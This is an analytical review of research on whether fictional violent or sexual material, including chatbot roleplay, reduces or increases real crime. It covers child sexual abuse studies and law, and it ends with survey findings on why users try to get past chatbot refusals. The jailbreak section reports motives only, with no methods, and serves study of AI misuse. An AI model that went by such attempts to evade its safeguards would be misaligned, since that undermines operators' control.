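An experiment that randomly assigns volunteers to activities can show that one activity made them angrier than another, but it provides much weaker evidence about crime. A student who presses a button to blast someone with loud noise knows that the experimenter has permitted it and that nobody will be badly hurt. Other experiments measure different behaviour. In *Effects of sexualized video games on online sexual harassment* (2019), 211 people played a game with sexualised or non-sexualised female characters and could then send sexist jokes to a partner. Sending these jokes is closer to online abuse than a noise blast is, but still very different from stalking.

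Researchers use such stand-ins because serious acts are rare and letting them happen would be unethical. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would make a real-harm request in the following month, and violent roleplay doubled this to 2 in 1,000. An experiment would need roughly 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Bushman's experiment had 600 people in total and measured their behaviour within minutes.

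Experimenters also decide who gets the material, which removes one source of bias but means that participants may not be people who would choose it. Bushman's students first rated ten activities, including hitting a punching bag, reading a short story and watching a comedy. Only 6 per cent of the men and 1 per cent of the women put the punching bag first. The experimenter asked the others whether they would hit it anyway, and nearly all agreed. The results therefore mostly describe people who preferred another activity. Adults who seek out violent roleplay may find it more satisfying, more provoking or both, compared with how these students found the punching bag.

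Zheng and colleagues' experiment on chatbot refusals has a similar problem, because participants had little reason to care about the answer to a question they hadn't chosen. To learn about jailbreak attempts, researchers would have to refuse people something they wanted and record what they typed next.

The laboratory evidence makes it hard to defend an outlet by claiming that it relieves aggression. But an outlet could still reduce harm by replacing a more harmful activity, as in Dahl and DellaVigna's model of cinema attendance. Bushman's experiment doesn't test this, because it compared hitting a bag with sitting quietly, and an angry chatbot user might otherwise have done something more harmful than sit quietly.

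Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that 10,000 quiet evenings lead to 10 real-harm requests, 10,000 evenings of violent roleplay lead to 15, and 10,000 evenings spent drinking and reading an ex-girlfriend's posts lead to 40. A perfect experiment comparing roleplay with quiet evenings would correctly show that roleplay raises such requests by half. But if roleplay replaced the 10,000 evenings of drinking and reading posts, it would prevent 25 requests, even though it calms nobody and has a slightly worse effect than a quiet evening.

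In practice, roleplay would replace some evenings of each kind. If *p* is the share that would have gone on drinking and brooding, the change in real-harm requests per 10,000 evenings is 5(1 − *p*) − 25*p*, or 5 − 30*p*. Permission reduces them if *p* is more than one in six and increases them if it is less. An experiment that assigns people to a quiet room can estimate the 10 and the 15, but it can't measure *p*, because the experimenter has already decided what the roleplay replaces.

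## Crime rates when pornography and violent films became available

When a government legalises pornography or a studio releases a violent film, people decide for themselves what to give up for it. Crime figures from before and after reflect that choice, which laboratory experiments leave out. They also count actual victims. But researchers can't control what else changes at the same time, and much of the work in this field involves trying to get round that problem.

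### Denmark and the Czech Republic

Denmark relaxed its rules on pornography in the 1960s. Esses (1985), in *Field Data on Availability of Pornography and Incidence of Sex Crime*, reviewed police figures published by the Danish criminologist Berl Kutchinsky. Reported sex crimes stayed fairly stable from 1948 to 1966 and then fell sharply until 1970. The fall began soon after non-violent sexual material became freely available in Copenhagen in 1965, and continued after violent material did in about 1967 or 1968. According to Kendall (2007), in *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet*, Kutchinsky found that rape did not increase after legalisation, while some other forms of sexual violence became less common.

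Esses thought the most appealing explanation was a mixture of more pornography, more permissive attitudes to sex and other, unidentified causes. Permissive attitudes make it harder to credit pornography with the fall in recorded crime, because they can change the figures even if offenders behave the same way. If Danes came to see a man exposing himself in a park as only a nuisance, fewer of them would have called the police.

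The change in Czechoslovakia was more abrupt. The communist government banned even *Playboy*, but after the revolution of 1989 pornography of all kinds quickly became available. In what is now the Czech Republic, reported child sexual abuse fell immediately, rose to peaks in 1995 and 1998, and then fell again. Reported rape rose briefly before returning to between about 500 and 750 cases a year, much as under communism, although there were more men in the population. Indecent exposure and peeping also declined. Murder, assault and robbery all increased over the same period.

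The best argument for substitution in the Czech figures is that sex crimes did not follow the general trend. However, child sexual abuse had already begun to fall before 1989, so pornography can't have started the decline. Besides making pornography available, the end of a dictatorship changes the police, the courts, how people earn a living and whether victims trust the authorities enough to report a crime. Robbery may have risen because there was more to steal, which would have little bearing on child abuse. The Czech experience makes it hard to believe that pornography causes a large and rapid rise in sex crime, but a modest effect in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

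Kendall describes three early studies, one of seven countries and two of American states, that found rape was more common where pornography was easier to get or soft-core magazines sold more copies. But young men buy a lot of pornography and commit a large share of rapes, so a state with many young men will tend to have high figures for both. Comparing a country with its own past avoids this problem, but other things that changed over the same period may also have affected crime. Researchers can partly address both problems by comparing how crime rates changed in places that got the material early and places that got it late.

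### Home internet in American states

Kendall, an economist, made this kind of comparison for the United States, using home internet access as a stand-in for access to pornography. Between 1998 and 2003, the share of households online rose from 24 to 64 per cent in North Dakota, but only from 28 to 47 per cent in New Mexico. By October 2003, a quarter of American internet users admitted they had visited an adult site that month.

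He first divided the states into quick and slow adopters of the internet. From 1995, when few homes were online, to 2003, reported rape fell by 4.7 per 100,000 residents in the quick states and by 2.5 in the slow ones. The difference, 2.2 per 100,000, is an estimate of the effect of getting the internet sooner, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they had between 1990 and 1995. Murder fell more slowly in the quick states, so they weren't simply becoming safer overall.

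For his main estimate, Kendall compared each state with itself in four different years, allowing for national trends and for differences in age structure, police numbers, drinking, computer ownership and other factors. Reported rape was about 7.3 per cent lower for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of households online. American police recorded 93,433 rapes in 2003, so a reduction of that size would mean about 6,800 fewer a year. He then reran the analysis with all 8,192 possible combinations of 13 of his control variables and got a negative estimate each time. This shows that his result didn't depend on choosing convenient controls from among those 13, although it can't rule out an unmeasured cause.

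People use the internet for many things, so Kendall looked for signs that pornography in particular was responsible. Of 25 other crimes, only prostitution showed a similar fall. The fall in rape was also greatest among males aged 15 to 19. Most of them lived with their parents, and they had gained the most from private access to pornography. The effect was also stronger in states with more young men per young woman, where he expected partners to be harder to find. This third sign is less convincing than the others because the sex ratio hardly differs between states. Males made up about 51.1 per cent of young people in a state at the lower quartile and 51.9 per cent at the upper quartile.

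The finding about teenagers fits the pornography explanation, but it is uncomfortable for advocates of fictional outlets on chatbots, because such outlets are for adults and many of the males whose behaviour seems to have changed were under 18. Boys may also have had fewer chances to commit rape because they stayed in to play online games, but they would then have had fewer chances to commit assault or burglary too, and those crimes didn't fall. Kendall accepts that he cannot fully separate pornography from the rest of the internet. His method would also miss any effect that took more than a year to appear, and it covers only rapes reported to the police, which are fewer than half of American rapes.

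### How an instrumental variable works

States that went online quickly may have differed from the rest in ways that control variables cannot capture. Economists often deal with this problem by looking for an *instrumental variable*, something that affects internet access but has no other connection with crime. Kendall tried sales taxes and subscriptions to pornographic magazines, but neither predicted internet access well enough to be useful.

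Germany offered a better candidate for a natural experiment. In the 2000s, DSL, the main German broadband technology, didn't work over more than about 4,200 metres of copper wire. If two similar villages shared an exchange, one 4,000 metres away and the other 4,400, only the nearer one could get broadband without expensive new cables. The distances dated from the 1960s, when engineers planned the West German telephone network. Wire length didn't affect the quality of a call, and nobody had chosen the distances with crime in mind.

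Nolte (2017), in *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder*, used this accident to study four German states. He compared changes in crime between the late 1990s, before broadband, and 2005 to 2008. Among municipalities that shared an exchange, those beyond the cut-off had about 4.81 percentage points less broadband coverage. His estimates imply that reported child sexual abuse also changed less favourably there, by about 0.284 cases per 10,000 people. If distance affected crime only through broadband, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of one point of coverage:

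0.284 / 4.81 ≈ 0.059 fewer cases per 10,000 people

When Nolte compared changes in child sexual abuse directly with the spread of broadband, he found almost no relationship. The fall appeared only when he used distance to the exchange as an instrument for broadband. One would expect this if the places that acquired broadband fastest were also becoming riskier for other reasons, but a reader who doubts the instrument has little reason to believe in the fall.

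Even a perfect instrument would isolate only the effect of broadband, which can change behavior in ways unrelated to pornography. Nolte mentions that other economists used German telephone distances in the same way and found that broadband reduced voter turnout, perhaps because people watched less television. The method also measures the effect only in places where the distance affected broadband access. These were mostly less built-up areas without their own exchange, and their residents may not have reacted as people in Berlin or Munich did.

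### Norway and Germany compared

Norway's government paid for broadband access points between 2000 and 2008 but had limited funds, so some areas got them earlier than others. *Broadband Internet* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2013) used this staggered rollout as an instrument for internet use and found that going online substantially increased reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes, the opposite of what Kendall had found in America.

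When an earlier draft came out in 2011, a commentary at Good Authority, a political science site, calculated what the draft's estimates implied. Each extra percentage point of internet use was associated with 0.14 more rapes and 0.16 more cases of child sexual abuse per 100,000 people. Internet use in Norway had risen by roughly 50 points, which would mean 7 more rapes and 8 more cases of child sexual abuse per 100,000. Since the total rates were about 15 and 25, the internet would have been responsible for about half of all reported rapes and a third of reported child sexual abuse. The commentator wanted to see a plain graph of the data before believing this.

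The German estimate looks even less plausible by the same test. The estimate is 0.059 fewer cases of child sexual abuse per 10,000 people for each percentage point of broadband coverage. On average, 84 per cent of households could get broadband, which would have prevented about 5 cases per 10,000. But the recorded rate was only about 1 per 10,000, both before and after broadband. Taken literally, the estimate implies that abuse would have risen sixfold without broadband. The true effect may be much smaller, since the margin of error for 10 points of coverage runs from 1.16 fewer cases per 10,000 to only 0.02 fewer, which is practically zero.

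The German and Norwegian findings on rape conflict less than their headline results suggest. Nolte found no effect in Germany, but he had usable rape figures for only 505 municipalities. His margin of error for a 10-point increase in broadband runs from 0.77 fewer rapes per 10,000 people to 0.91 more, when the average rate was 0.67. The Norwegian draft implied an increase of 0.14 per 10,000 for the same 10 points. Nolte's study could have missed an effect of that size, or one several times larger in either direction. The German result is therefore not evidence that the internet leaves rape unchanged.

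The findings conflict more on child sexual abuse. It fell in Germany, while Nolte reads the Norwegian study as finding no response to broadband. The results may differ partly because the Norwegian study followed changes from year to year, whereas Nolte compared two periods nine years apart. In any case, differing results from two wealthy European countries are a poor basis for predicting what will happen on a chatbot.

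### Reports, meetings and material

Bhuller and colleagues list three ways the internet could change recorded sex crime. It can change how many victims report to the police, for example by helping them find a support group. It can change how often potential offenders and victims meet, since people arrange dates and make friends online but may also stay at home more. Third, the material people see online can change their inclination to commit a crime. Only this third way is relevant to fictional outlets.

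In Norway, charges and convictions rose along with reports. If victims had only become more willing to report, one might expect many of the additional cases to be weak and be dropped before trial. None of the team's analyses indicated that reporting was the cause. In Germany, Nolte found no change in the share of cases that the police solved. He did find weak signs that broadband had encouraged reporting. If it had, child sexual abuse fell by more than the recorded amount.

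It is harder to rule out that broadband changed how often offenders and victims met. Nolte found that broadband had no effect on crime in general, and cites research that found it did not change how much time Germans spent at home or out with friends. Neither finding is much evidence about men who use the internet to look for victims. Nolte acknowledges that he could not investigate this, and that doing so would add a good deal to our understanding.

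Both teams then attributed at least part of what remained to sexual or violent material. Bhuller and colleagues thought that more pornography had possibly increased men's propensity to commit sex crimes. Diegmann (2019), in *The internet effects on sex crime offenses*, concluded that "extreme media" played an important role in reducing sex crimes. (André Diegmann and André Nolte are the same economist, who changed his name between versions of the study.) Neither team had data on what any offender had watched. Both inferred the material's role by ruling out other explanations. This method yielded a harmful effect in one country and a protective one in the other, which suggests that other factors may still be influencing the results.

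In the German study, recorded cases of illegal pornography increased with broadband. Nolte (2016), in *Sex Crime, Murder, and Broadband Internet Expansion*, an early draft, notes that over 90 per cent of this material involved children and suggests that some potential offenders used it as a substitute for abuse. Even if he is right, much of this material, unlike a story about invented adults, may have recorded the abuse of other children, so some of the harm would have shifted to them.

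### The missing neighbours

The 2016 draft also contains a finding that complicates the German result considerably. As well as crime in each municipality, Nolte looked at crime in the municipalities next to it. Full broadband coverage in one place went with about 3.7 fewer cases of child sexual abuse per 10,000 people there, but with 1.3 more cases in the neighbouring places and 1.5 more rapes. (The draft describes these as effects of a single percentage point of coverage, but this must be a slip, because one point could not prevent 3.7 cases where there was only about one to begin with.)

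The average municipality in the study had 5.6 neighbours. If each neighbour was about as large as the municipality in the middle, 1.3 extra cases in each would add up to roughly 7, about twice the number prevented. This is a crude sum, and chance could account for either estimate, but it shows how a real local fall could coexist with an overall rise. Nolte gave a practical reason to take this possibility seriously. The average municipality was only about 3 kilometres from centre to edge, American sex offenders typically travel about that far, and someone who goes to the next village is less likely to be recognised. The abstracts of the 2017 version and the 2019 article omit the neighbours and present the fall as substitution.

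The draft differed from the later versions in other ways. Broadband seemed to reduce sex crime in the tenth of municipalities where such crime had been most common, and to increase it in the rest. These municipalities were small, so a single case could change the rate a great deal, and the estimated increase only just reached the most lenient threshold for statistical significance. Nolte also calculated that Germany would have had 9.2 per cent less sex crime without broadband, mainly because of fewer rapes and fewer offences involving illegal pornography.

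Researchers often change their analysis between drafts, for good or bad reasons. The later versions made closer comparisons, between places that shared an exchange in the same years, and excluded some remote municipalities that had broadband despite their distance. But they should have explained why they dropped the finding about neighbours, because displacement would mean that the fall in one municipality was no gain for children in the district as a whole.

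### The night YouTube went down

On 16 October 2018, YouTube stopped working around the world from 9 to 11 p.m. Eastern time. Traffic to the pornography site Pornhub rose to 12 per cent above average when the outage began and to 21 per cent above average an hour later. Gibbons and Rossi (2020), in *When You Can’t Tube… Impact of a Major YouTube Outage on Rapes*, treated the outage as a natural experiment, in which an outside event takes the place of random assignment. They used records from 295 American police agencies serving 6.4 per cent of the population. These agencies recorded 11 rapes in the 24 hours from the start of the outage, compared with 6.5 on an average day.

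Reported rapes fell during the outage, and the whole increase came in the 22 hours afterwards. Gibbons and Rossi therefore rejected the idea that bored men had committed rapes because they had nothing to watch. They argued that the additional pornography had aroused some men, and that aroused people think less about the consequences of their actions. Other crimes did not increase.

This is a lot to infer from one day. The usual formulas for statistical significance are unreliable when only one day out of 820 is different, and here they make the result look almost certain. A better test is to pick days at random and count how many look as unusual as the day of the outage. About 9 per cent did, or 15 per cent after adjusting for the calendar and long-term trends. The figure fell to about 1 per cent when the comparison was limited to a few weeks around the outage or to other Tuesdays, but four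 of the 117 Tuesdays had more reported rapes than this one.

The same records show how misleading a change on a single day can be. Alcohol offences fell by about 19 after the outage, from a daily average of 53. With the full set of adjustments, this fall was more unusual than the increase in rape, occurring on about 8 per cent of random days. Yet it seems unlikely that losing YouTube for two hours reduced Americans' drinking until the following evening.

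The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Pornhub's traffic rose by about a fifth at most, for two hours, while reported rape rose by two-thirds over a day. If such a small change in viewing had such a large effect, ordinary variation in pornography viewing should produce large daily swings in rape. Coincidence seems a better explanation, and the study is only weak evidence for escalation.

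### Violent films and same-night assaults

Films provide a much better test because new ones come out all the time. Dahl and DellaVigna had data on 1,563 weekend days between 1995 and 2004 and on nearly 2.3 million assaults. They used a parents' website that rates violence in films from 0 to 10. *Runaway Bride* counts as non-violent, *Spider-Man* as mildly violent and *Hannibal* as strongly violent. The audience for strongly violent films ranged from almost nobody on some weekends to 12 million Americans on others.

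After Dahl and DellaVigna allowed for the time of year, they found fewer assaults on days when violent films drew large audiences. Before this adjustment, there were more assaults on days with large audiences for either violent or harmless films, because both cinema-going and fighting increase in summer and on holidays. Dahl and DellaVigna also adjusted for the weather and for popular television programmes, since rain might both increase cinema audiences and reduce street fighting.

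The study also used an instrumental variable, estimating each Saturday's film audience from the following Saturday's. This was possible because a film's audience usually shrinks by a predictable amount each week. A storm or a big sporting event on the first Saturday wouldn't affect the estimate. With this method, the fall in assaults was somewhat larger, which makes it less likely that a passing event caused it.

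Between 6 p.m. and midnight, each additional million people watching strongly violent films reduced assaults by 1.3 per cent, and each additional million watching mildly violent ones reduced them by 1.1 per cent. Non-violent films had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Over a weekend, violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults.

The simplest explanation for the drop in assaults during the evening is that the cinema keeps people occupied, especially the young men who commit many of the assaults and are drawn to violent films. Dahl and DellaVigna found that films popular with young men reduced violence even after accounting for how violent the films were. An exciting film with little bloodshed might therefore reduce violence as much, if the same men went to see it.

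Assaults also fell between midnight and 6 a.m., when the films had ended and were no longer keeping viewers occupied. The fall was 1.9 per cent for each million viewers of strongly violent films and 2.1 per cent for each million viewers of mildly violent ones. Alcohol is the most likely reason, since someone who leaves a cinema at 11 p.m. has missed several hours of drinking. The fall was larger for assaults that involved alcohol or drugs. It also seemed large in bars and nightclubs, although there were too few assaults there for a precise estimate.

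These numbers are weak evidence that violence on screen makes some people more aggressive. Strongly violent films attract the most aggressive audiences, so if content made no difference, they should have produced the largest fall in violent crime after midnight. Instead, the fall was about the same as for mildly violent films. Dahl and DellaVigna take this as indirect evidence that violent films arouse aggression, as laboratory experiments found, but that whatever viewers would otherwise have done that evening usually leads to more violence.

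### From crime rates to chatbots

The film study is the best evidence here that violent entertainment can reduce harm by replacing something worse. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a company allowed violent roleplay, because people can do that on a phone in a bar, or at home beside a partner they are angry with. Dahl and DellaVigna also studied rented films, which people watch at home, and found broadly similar but much less certain results. But entertainment doesn't always reduce violence, and they mention research by Dahl and another economist, David Card, which found that domestic violence increased on days with professional football games, especially when the local team lost unexpectedly.

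The broadband studies covered a far bigger change in access to pornography than any AI company could make by relaxing its rules. In Norway, Germany and the United States, many people went from buying magazines and renting videos to having almost unlimited pornography at home. An adult who gains access to explicit stories on a chatbot already has that. Whatever effect broadband had on sex crime, one more source of sexual material should have a much smaller one, unless roleplay gives people something that videos don't.

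Unlike pornography or a violent film, an AI roleplay responds to its user, which could make it a more satisfying substitute for abusing someone or better practice for it. The population studies cannot show which, because the material they cover was not interactive.

Violent crime and attempts to misuse a chatbot are also different outcomes. People rarely need a chatbot's advice to commit rape or start a pub fight, so violence in a city could rise or fall without changing the number of misuse attempts in a company's logs. The occupied-time effect might work differently for requests, because a violent film keeps a potential attacker away from potential victims, while a violent roleplay keeps a potential misuser at the keyboard with the chatbot already open.

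## Fictional substitutes and people at risk of abusing children

The Czech and German declines in reported child sexual abuse are one reason to ask whether fictional sexual material could keep some people who are attracted to children from abusing them. Being wrong about whether fiction substitutes for abuse would do the most harm here, and researchers have studied people attracted to children more closely than they have studied users of violent roleplay.

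*Differentiating Men With Sexual Interest in Children* explains that many people who are attracted to children never offend, and that some offenders don't have this attraction but act out of opportunity, stress or poor self-control. Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, cite estimates that attraction is the main or only motive for 25 to 50 per cent of people in prison for child sexual abuse. A sexual substitute would do little to prevent abuse by the rest.

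### What follows a conviction for abuse images

Researchers know most about people whom the police have caught with images of real abuse. Each image records a crime against a child, so this evidence isn't about fiction. But if looking at sexual material about children usually led to abuse, one would expect to see that pattern in this group.

In *Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses*, Seto, Hanson and Babchishin (2011) examined whether online sexual offenders had previously committed contact offences, meaning sexual offences involving physical contact with a victim. Of 4,464 online offenders, 12 per cent had an official record of a contact offence. In the six studies that included offenders' own accounts, 55 per cent of 523 people admitted to one.

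Much of this gap probably comes from crimes that never reached the police. But the two percentages also describe different groups of people, and Seto and his co-authors cautioned that some confessions might be false. *Prioritizing Indecent Image Offenders*, a review meant to help British police decide whom to investigate first, uses 12 and 55 per cent as lower and upper bounds. Neither figure measures how often people go from viewing abuse images to abusing a child, because some abuse a child first.

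Studies that follow people after a conviction are more useful for this. Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of recidivism rates*, combined 30 samples totalling 25,978 people. According to official records, 1.5 per cent committed a new contact offence within about five years, and 4.1 per cent a new image offence. Among those whose known sexual offences all involved images, 0.6 per cent went on to a recorded contact offence, compared with 8.8 per cent of those who already had a contact offence on record.

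In *Temporal Order of Sexual Offending Is Risk-Relevant*, about 1 to 2 per cent of 543,024 men convicted of non-sexual crimes had a recorded sexual offence within five years. So men convicted only of image offences were caught for contact offences at about the same rate as other convicted men were caught for any sexual offence.

Official records miss a lot of reoffending too. In self-report studies, 38.3 per cent of people admitted new image offences, about nine times the official rate. Multiplying the 0.6 per cent by nine gives about 5 per cent, but this is probably too high, because a child abused in person can identify the offender. Two studies of self-reported new contact offences found rates of 3.8 per cent and zero after about two and a half years, but both used volunteers in German treatment programmes, who may have been unusually determined not to offend.

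These studies are good evidence that most people convicted only of image offences don't soon go on to a detected contact offence. They can't show whether the images substituted for contact offending, because nobody knows what the same men would have done without them. The images raised the risk by half if 0.4 per cent of the men would otherwise have committed a recorded contact offence, but lowered it by a third if 0.9 per cent would have. Arrest, prison or treatment may also have affected the men's behaviour.

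### Surveys about dolls and fiction

Researchers studying material that involves no real child have mostly had to rely on self-reports. In *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, Harper and Lievesley (2022) compared 85 men who owned such a doll with 120 men who were attracted to children but did not own one. They recruited participants through forums for doll owners and two peer-support forums for people attracted to children.

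The owners said they were less willing than non-owners to abuse a child in imagined situations, scoring 1.4 against 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. But only 79 of the 205 men completed this questionnaire, and Harper and Lievesley knew of no research linking its scores to actual offending. When asked about their real behaviour since the age of 18, 15 of 74 owners (20 per cent) and 16 of 102 non-owners (16 per cent) reported sexual activity with a child.

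This difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to be reassuring. The margin of error runs from about 7 percentage points fewer offenders among doll owners to 16 points more. Some of the men may also have offended before they bought a doll.

Harper and Lievesley found no specific evidence that dolls either protect children or endanger them. A year later, Lievesley and colleagues, including Harper, described the same data as supporting a possible cathartic effect, which goes beyond the original conclusion. Only one of the 85 owners mentioned preventing offending when they could describe other uses for their dolls in their own words. In another survey, described in the research review *Child-like sex dolls*, owners attracted to children reported less compulsive sexual behaviour since they began using dolls, but they were judging this in hindsight.

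Lievesley and Harper (2026), in *Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials*, surveyed 733 people about fictional sexual material depicting children. People who used it reported more willingness to offend than those who didn't, but this link disappeared when the analysis accounted for other factors. Reported willingness was lower among people who were more sexually satisfied and higher among those with permissive attitudes to sex between adults and children.

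That doesn't show that fiction has no effect. If fiction makes people's attitudes more permissive, and those attitudes make them more willing to offend, an analysis that compares only people with the same attitudes would hide the harm. It could hide a benefit in the same way, if fiction made people more satisfied and therefore less willing to offend.

The largest comparison comes from a conference poster, *Not all Child Sexual Exploitation Material (CSEM) users are the same* (Samithamby, Quinten and Babchishin, 2025), based on an anonymous survey of 2,949 people on a darknet forum. Of the 1,177 who said they viewed only fictional material, 0.5 per cent reported sexual contact with a child offline, compared with 7.9 per cent of the 1,760 who viewed both fictional and real material.

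This might mean that fiction protects children, or that people who are less likely to offend are more likely to stick to fiction. The second explanation has some support, since those who viewed both kinds were more likely to hold attitudes that excuse offending and to know someone who had real abuse images. Almost all the forum users who viewed real abuse images also used fiction, and only 12 did not.

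The poster also reports that about 39 per cent of each group had flirted or had sexual conversations with a fictional child, a category that included roleplay and AI. Such conversations were about as common in the group with many self-reported offenders as in the group with few. But the poster doesn't compare people who had these conversations with people who didn't, so it can't show whether roleplay affects offending.

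### People searching for abuse material

The Finnish group Protect Children has surveyed people as they search for child sexual abuse material. Anyone who entered one of 179 known search terms on certain dark-web search engines saw a link to an anonymous questionnaire instead of results. Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,546 responses from 2021 in *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online*. Of the respondents, 42 per cent said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing such material, and 10 per cent said they did so weekly or nearly every time. More than half feared that viewing it might lead them to sexual acts against a child or another person.

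These figures are alarming, but they don't show whether viewing abuse images led people to seek contact. The survey had no comparison group of people who had never viewed such images, and those who sought contact afterwards might have done so anyway. Daily viewers were more likely to have sought contact than occasional viewers (61 per cent against 23), but a stronger interest in children could explain both the frequent viewing and the attempts at contact. The respondents were also a small minority of the 108,330 people who opened the survey, and some may have exaggerated or hidden what they had done.

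A representative survey of 1,473 British men, described by Wired-Gov, avoids the problem of relying on volunteers. In it, 7 per cent reported at least one sexual behaviour against children online, such as viewing abuse material or having sexual conversations with a child. These men were two to three times as likely as other men to say they would have sexual contact with a young child if nobody would find out. Even a representative survey can't show whether the online behaviour or the willingness to have sexual contact came first.

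Offenders' explanations conflict. In Protect Children's *2KNOW*, many respondents said they viewed abuse material to avoid harming a child directly, although the children in the images had already been abused. In a later survey, some described AI-generated material as a "gateway", and Soloveva's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* quotes one who said that "eventually the novelty wears off and you need to see the real thing". Offenders may give the first explanation to excuse themselves or the second to blame the material.

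Even people's statements about their own limits may be unreliable. *Drivers and deterrents of child sexual offending* (2024), an Australian study, examined a darknet forum whose members claimed not to commit contact offences. Some members admitted on the forum that they had committed such offences.

### The dispute over legal substitutes

No randomised trial has tested a substitute, and one would be very hard to run. If 0.6 per cent of men would otherwise have a recorded contact offence within five years, researchers would need about 7,800 men in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of that rate. They would also have to give out material that is illegal in some countries, knowing that it might lead to abuse. Harper and Lievesley suggest following doll owners from the time of purchase and studying controlled use in therapy.

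Researchers who favour exploring legal substitutes argue that people attracted to children have the same need for sexual satisfaction as anyone else but cannot lawfully meet it with children. Lievesley and colleagues use a model in which attraction gives a person a motive to offend, but the person acts on it only if something else is present, such as antisocial traits, stress or access to a victim. On this view, fiction might help by weakening the motive. They object to governments restricting such material on the basis of hypothetical fears.

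Opponents reply that pairing sexual pleasure with a fantasy about children could strengthen the attraction, and that having a compliant substitute might make abuse seem acceptable. Some also think such material is wrong even if it never causes abuse. A 2019 report for the Australian Institute of Criminology called it "reasonable to assume" that dolls could increase abuse, but noted that there was no evidence of therapeutic benefits. Harper and Lievesley point out that the report had no evidence of harm either.

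Caution alone doesn't settle whether to allow fictional substitutes, because a ban would leave more children at risk if substitutes reduce abuse, and allowing them would do so if they increase it. The effect may also vary from person to person. *Are Sex Drive and Hypersexuality Associated with Pedophilic Interest*, a survey of men in the community, found that sexual fantasies about children were linked to contact offending among men with previous convictions for other crimes, but not among men without them. If fiction works similarly, the danger would come mainly from users with criminal records, and a chatbot company can't check those records.

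### Harm to children in the images, and to investigations

The debate about substitution concerns what users do next, but AI-generated images can harm children even if the viewer never approaches one, because the images may not be wholly fictional. Ofcom's *Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* (2026) introduces Protect Children's latest survey, which had 20,592 respondents. According to Soloveva, about three in ten had viewed AI-generated abuse material. Of those, 64 per cent had viewed altered images of real children, and the same share had viewed images derived from existing abuse material.

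Protect Children's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* (2026) says that 35 per cent of respondents had viewed or created AI-generated material, and that half of these were involved in commissioning or producing it for profit.

Realistic images also make it harder to find children who need help. Three in five respondents couldn't tell AI-generated images from real ones. Investigators with the same difficulty could spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist, or dismiss a picture of a real child. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Baskurt and colleagues note that police already have more cases than they can investigate.

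Written fiction avoids most of these problems, as long as it doesn't describe a real child. It is therefore less harmful than images in these respects, but that doesn't show that it prevents abuse.

### The law in late 2026

In the United States, whether someone can be prosecuted over obscene AI-generated images of children can depend on what they do with them. On 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled that the government could not prosecute Steven Anderegg for possessing such images in his own home. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) explains that the court relied on Supreme Court precedents on private possession of obscene material and on virtual images. The ruling didn't cover his other charges, which included producing and distributing the images and sending them to a child. One judge agreed with the result but wanted more guidance from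 the Supreme Court, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026).

The law treats receiving such material differently. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, another federal appeals court rejected a challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images, holding that the Constitution doesn't protect obscene images even if the children are fictional. His lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The statute in both cases covers visual depictions, so it doesn't apply to text-only roleplay.

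Britain has moved towards tighter control. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, makes it an offence to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. But the Act's published text (2026) marked the offence in England and Wales as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that the Act also requires AI chatbots to protect users from illegal content, including child sexual abuse material. As of 2023, owning a child-like doll was legal in Britain, but importing one was not.

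Lievesley and colleagues reported in 2023 that Australia criminalised written as well as visual sexual material about children, so a chatbot roleplay could be illegal there even if it involved no images or real child.

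## Surveys and chat logs on why people try to get past refusals

A fictional outlet can directly prevent only the jailbreak attempts that people make because they want fiction. The share of attempts made for this reason therefore limits how much an outlet could directly reduce the total, and much of that reduction would come from counting the same requests differently. Nobody has measured this share directly, but researchers have asked users why they try to get past refusals and have read large collections of user prompts.

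### What users say

Grosse and Ebert recruited their 906 regular chatbot users from a larger sample that closely matched British adults in age, gender and ethnicity, so their survey is a better guide to ordinary users than posts on a jailbreak forum would be. Of the 906, 231 had tried to get output that a chatbot had refused to give. They made up 25 per cent of everyone surveyed, 28 per cent of those who answered the question about refusals, and about two-thirds of those who had met a refusal. Grosse and Ebert variously describe the share who had tried jailbreaking as "a fourth", 28 per cent and "nearly a third".

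Of those 231 people, 129 (56 per cent) said they wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities or limits, 121 (52 per cent) wanted entertainment and 120 (52 per cent) wanted particular information. People could choose more than one reason. It is unclear how many did, because the paper's counts of people who gave one reason (191), two (65) and all three (38) add up to 294, more than the 231 who had tried.

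The survey did not list fiction as an answer. Someone who wanted a love scene might have ticked entertainment, but so might someone who wanted to make the chatbot swear. A thriller writer asking how a poison works could have ticked information. The share of people who wanted fiction could therefore be higher or lower than the 52 per cent who wanted entertainment. Besides the author with the gory scene, only one person added a reason, which was that the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. That person needed a chatbot that interpreted requests more accurately, and looser rules on fiction might not have helped.

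The people who were exploring limits are a problem for the outlet argument, because they could go on to test the limits of a more permissive system. The survey also counted people rather than attempts. Grosse and Ebert asked whether participants had ever tried, and 114 had done so once and 117 more often. The group of 117 could include both someone who tried three times in a year and someone who tried every night, which would be more than a hundred times as many attempts.

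### How much of the traffic is fiction

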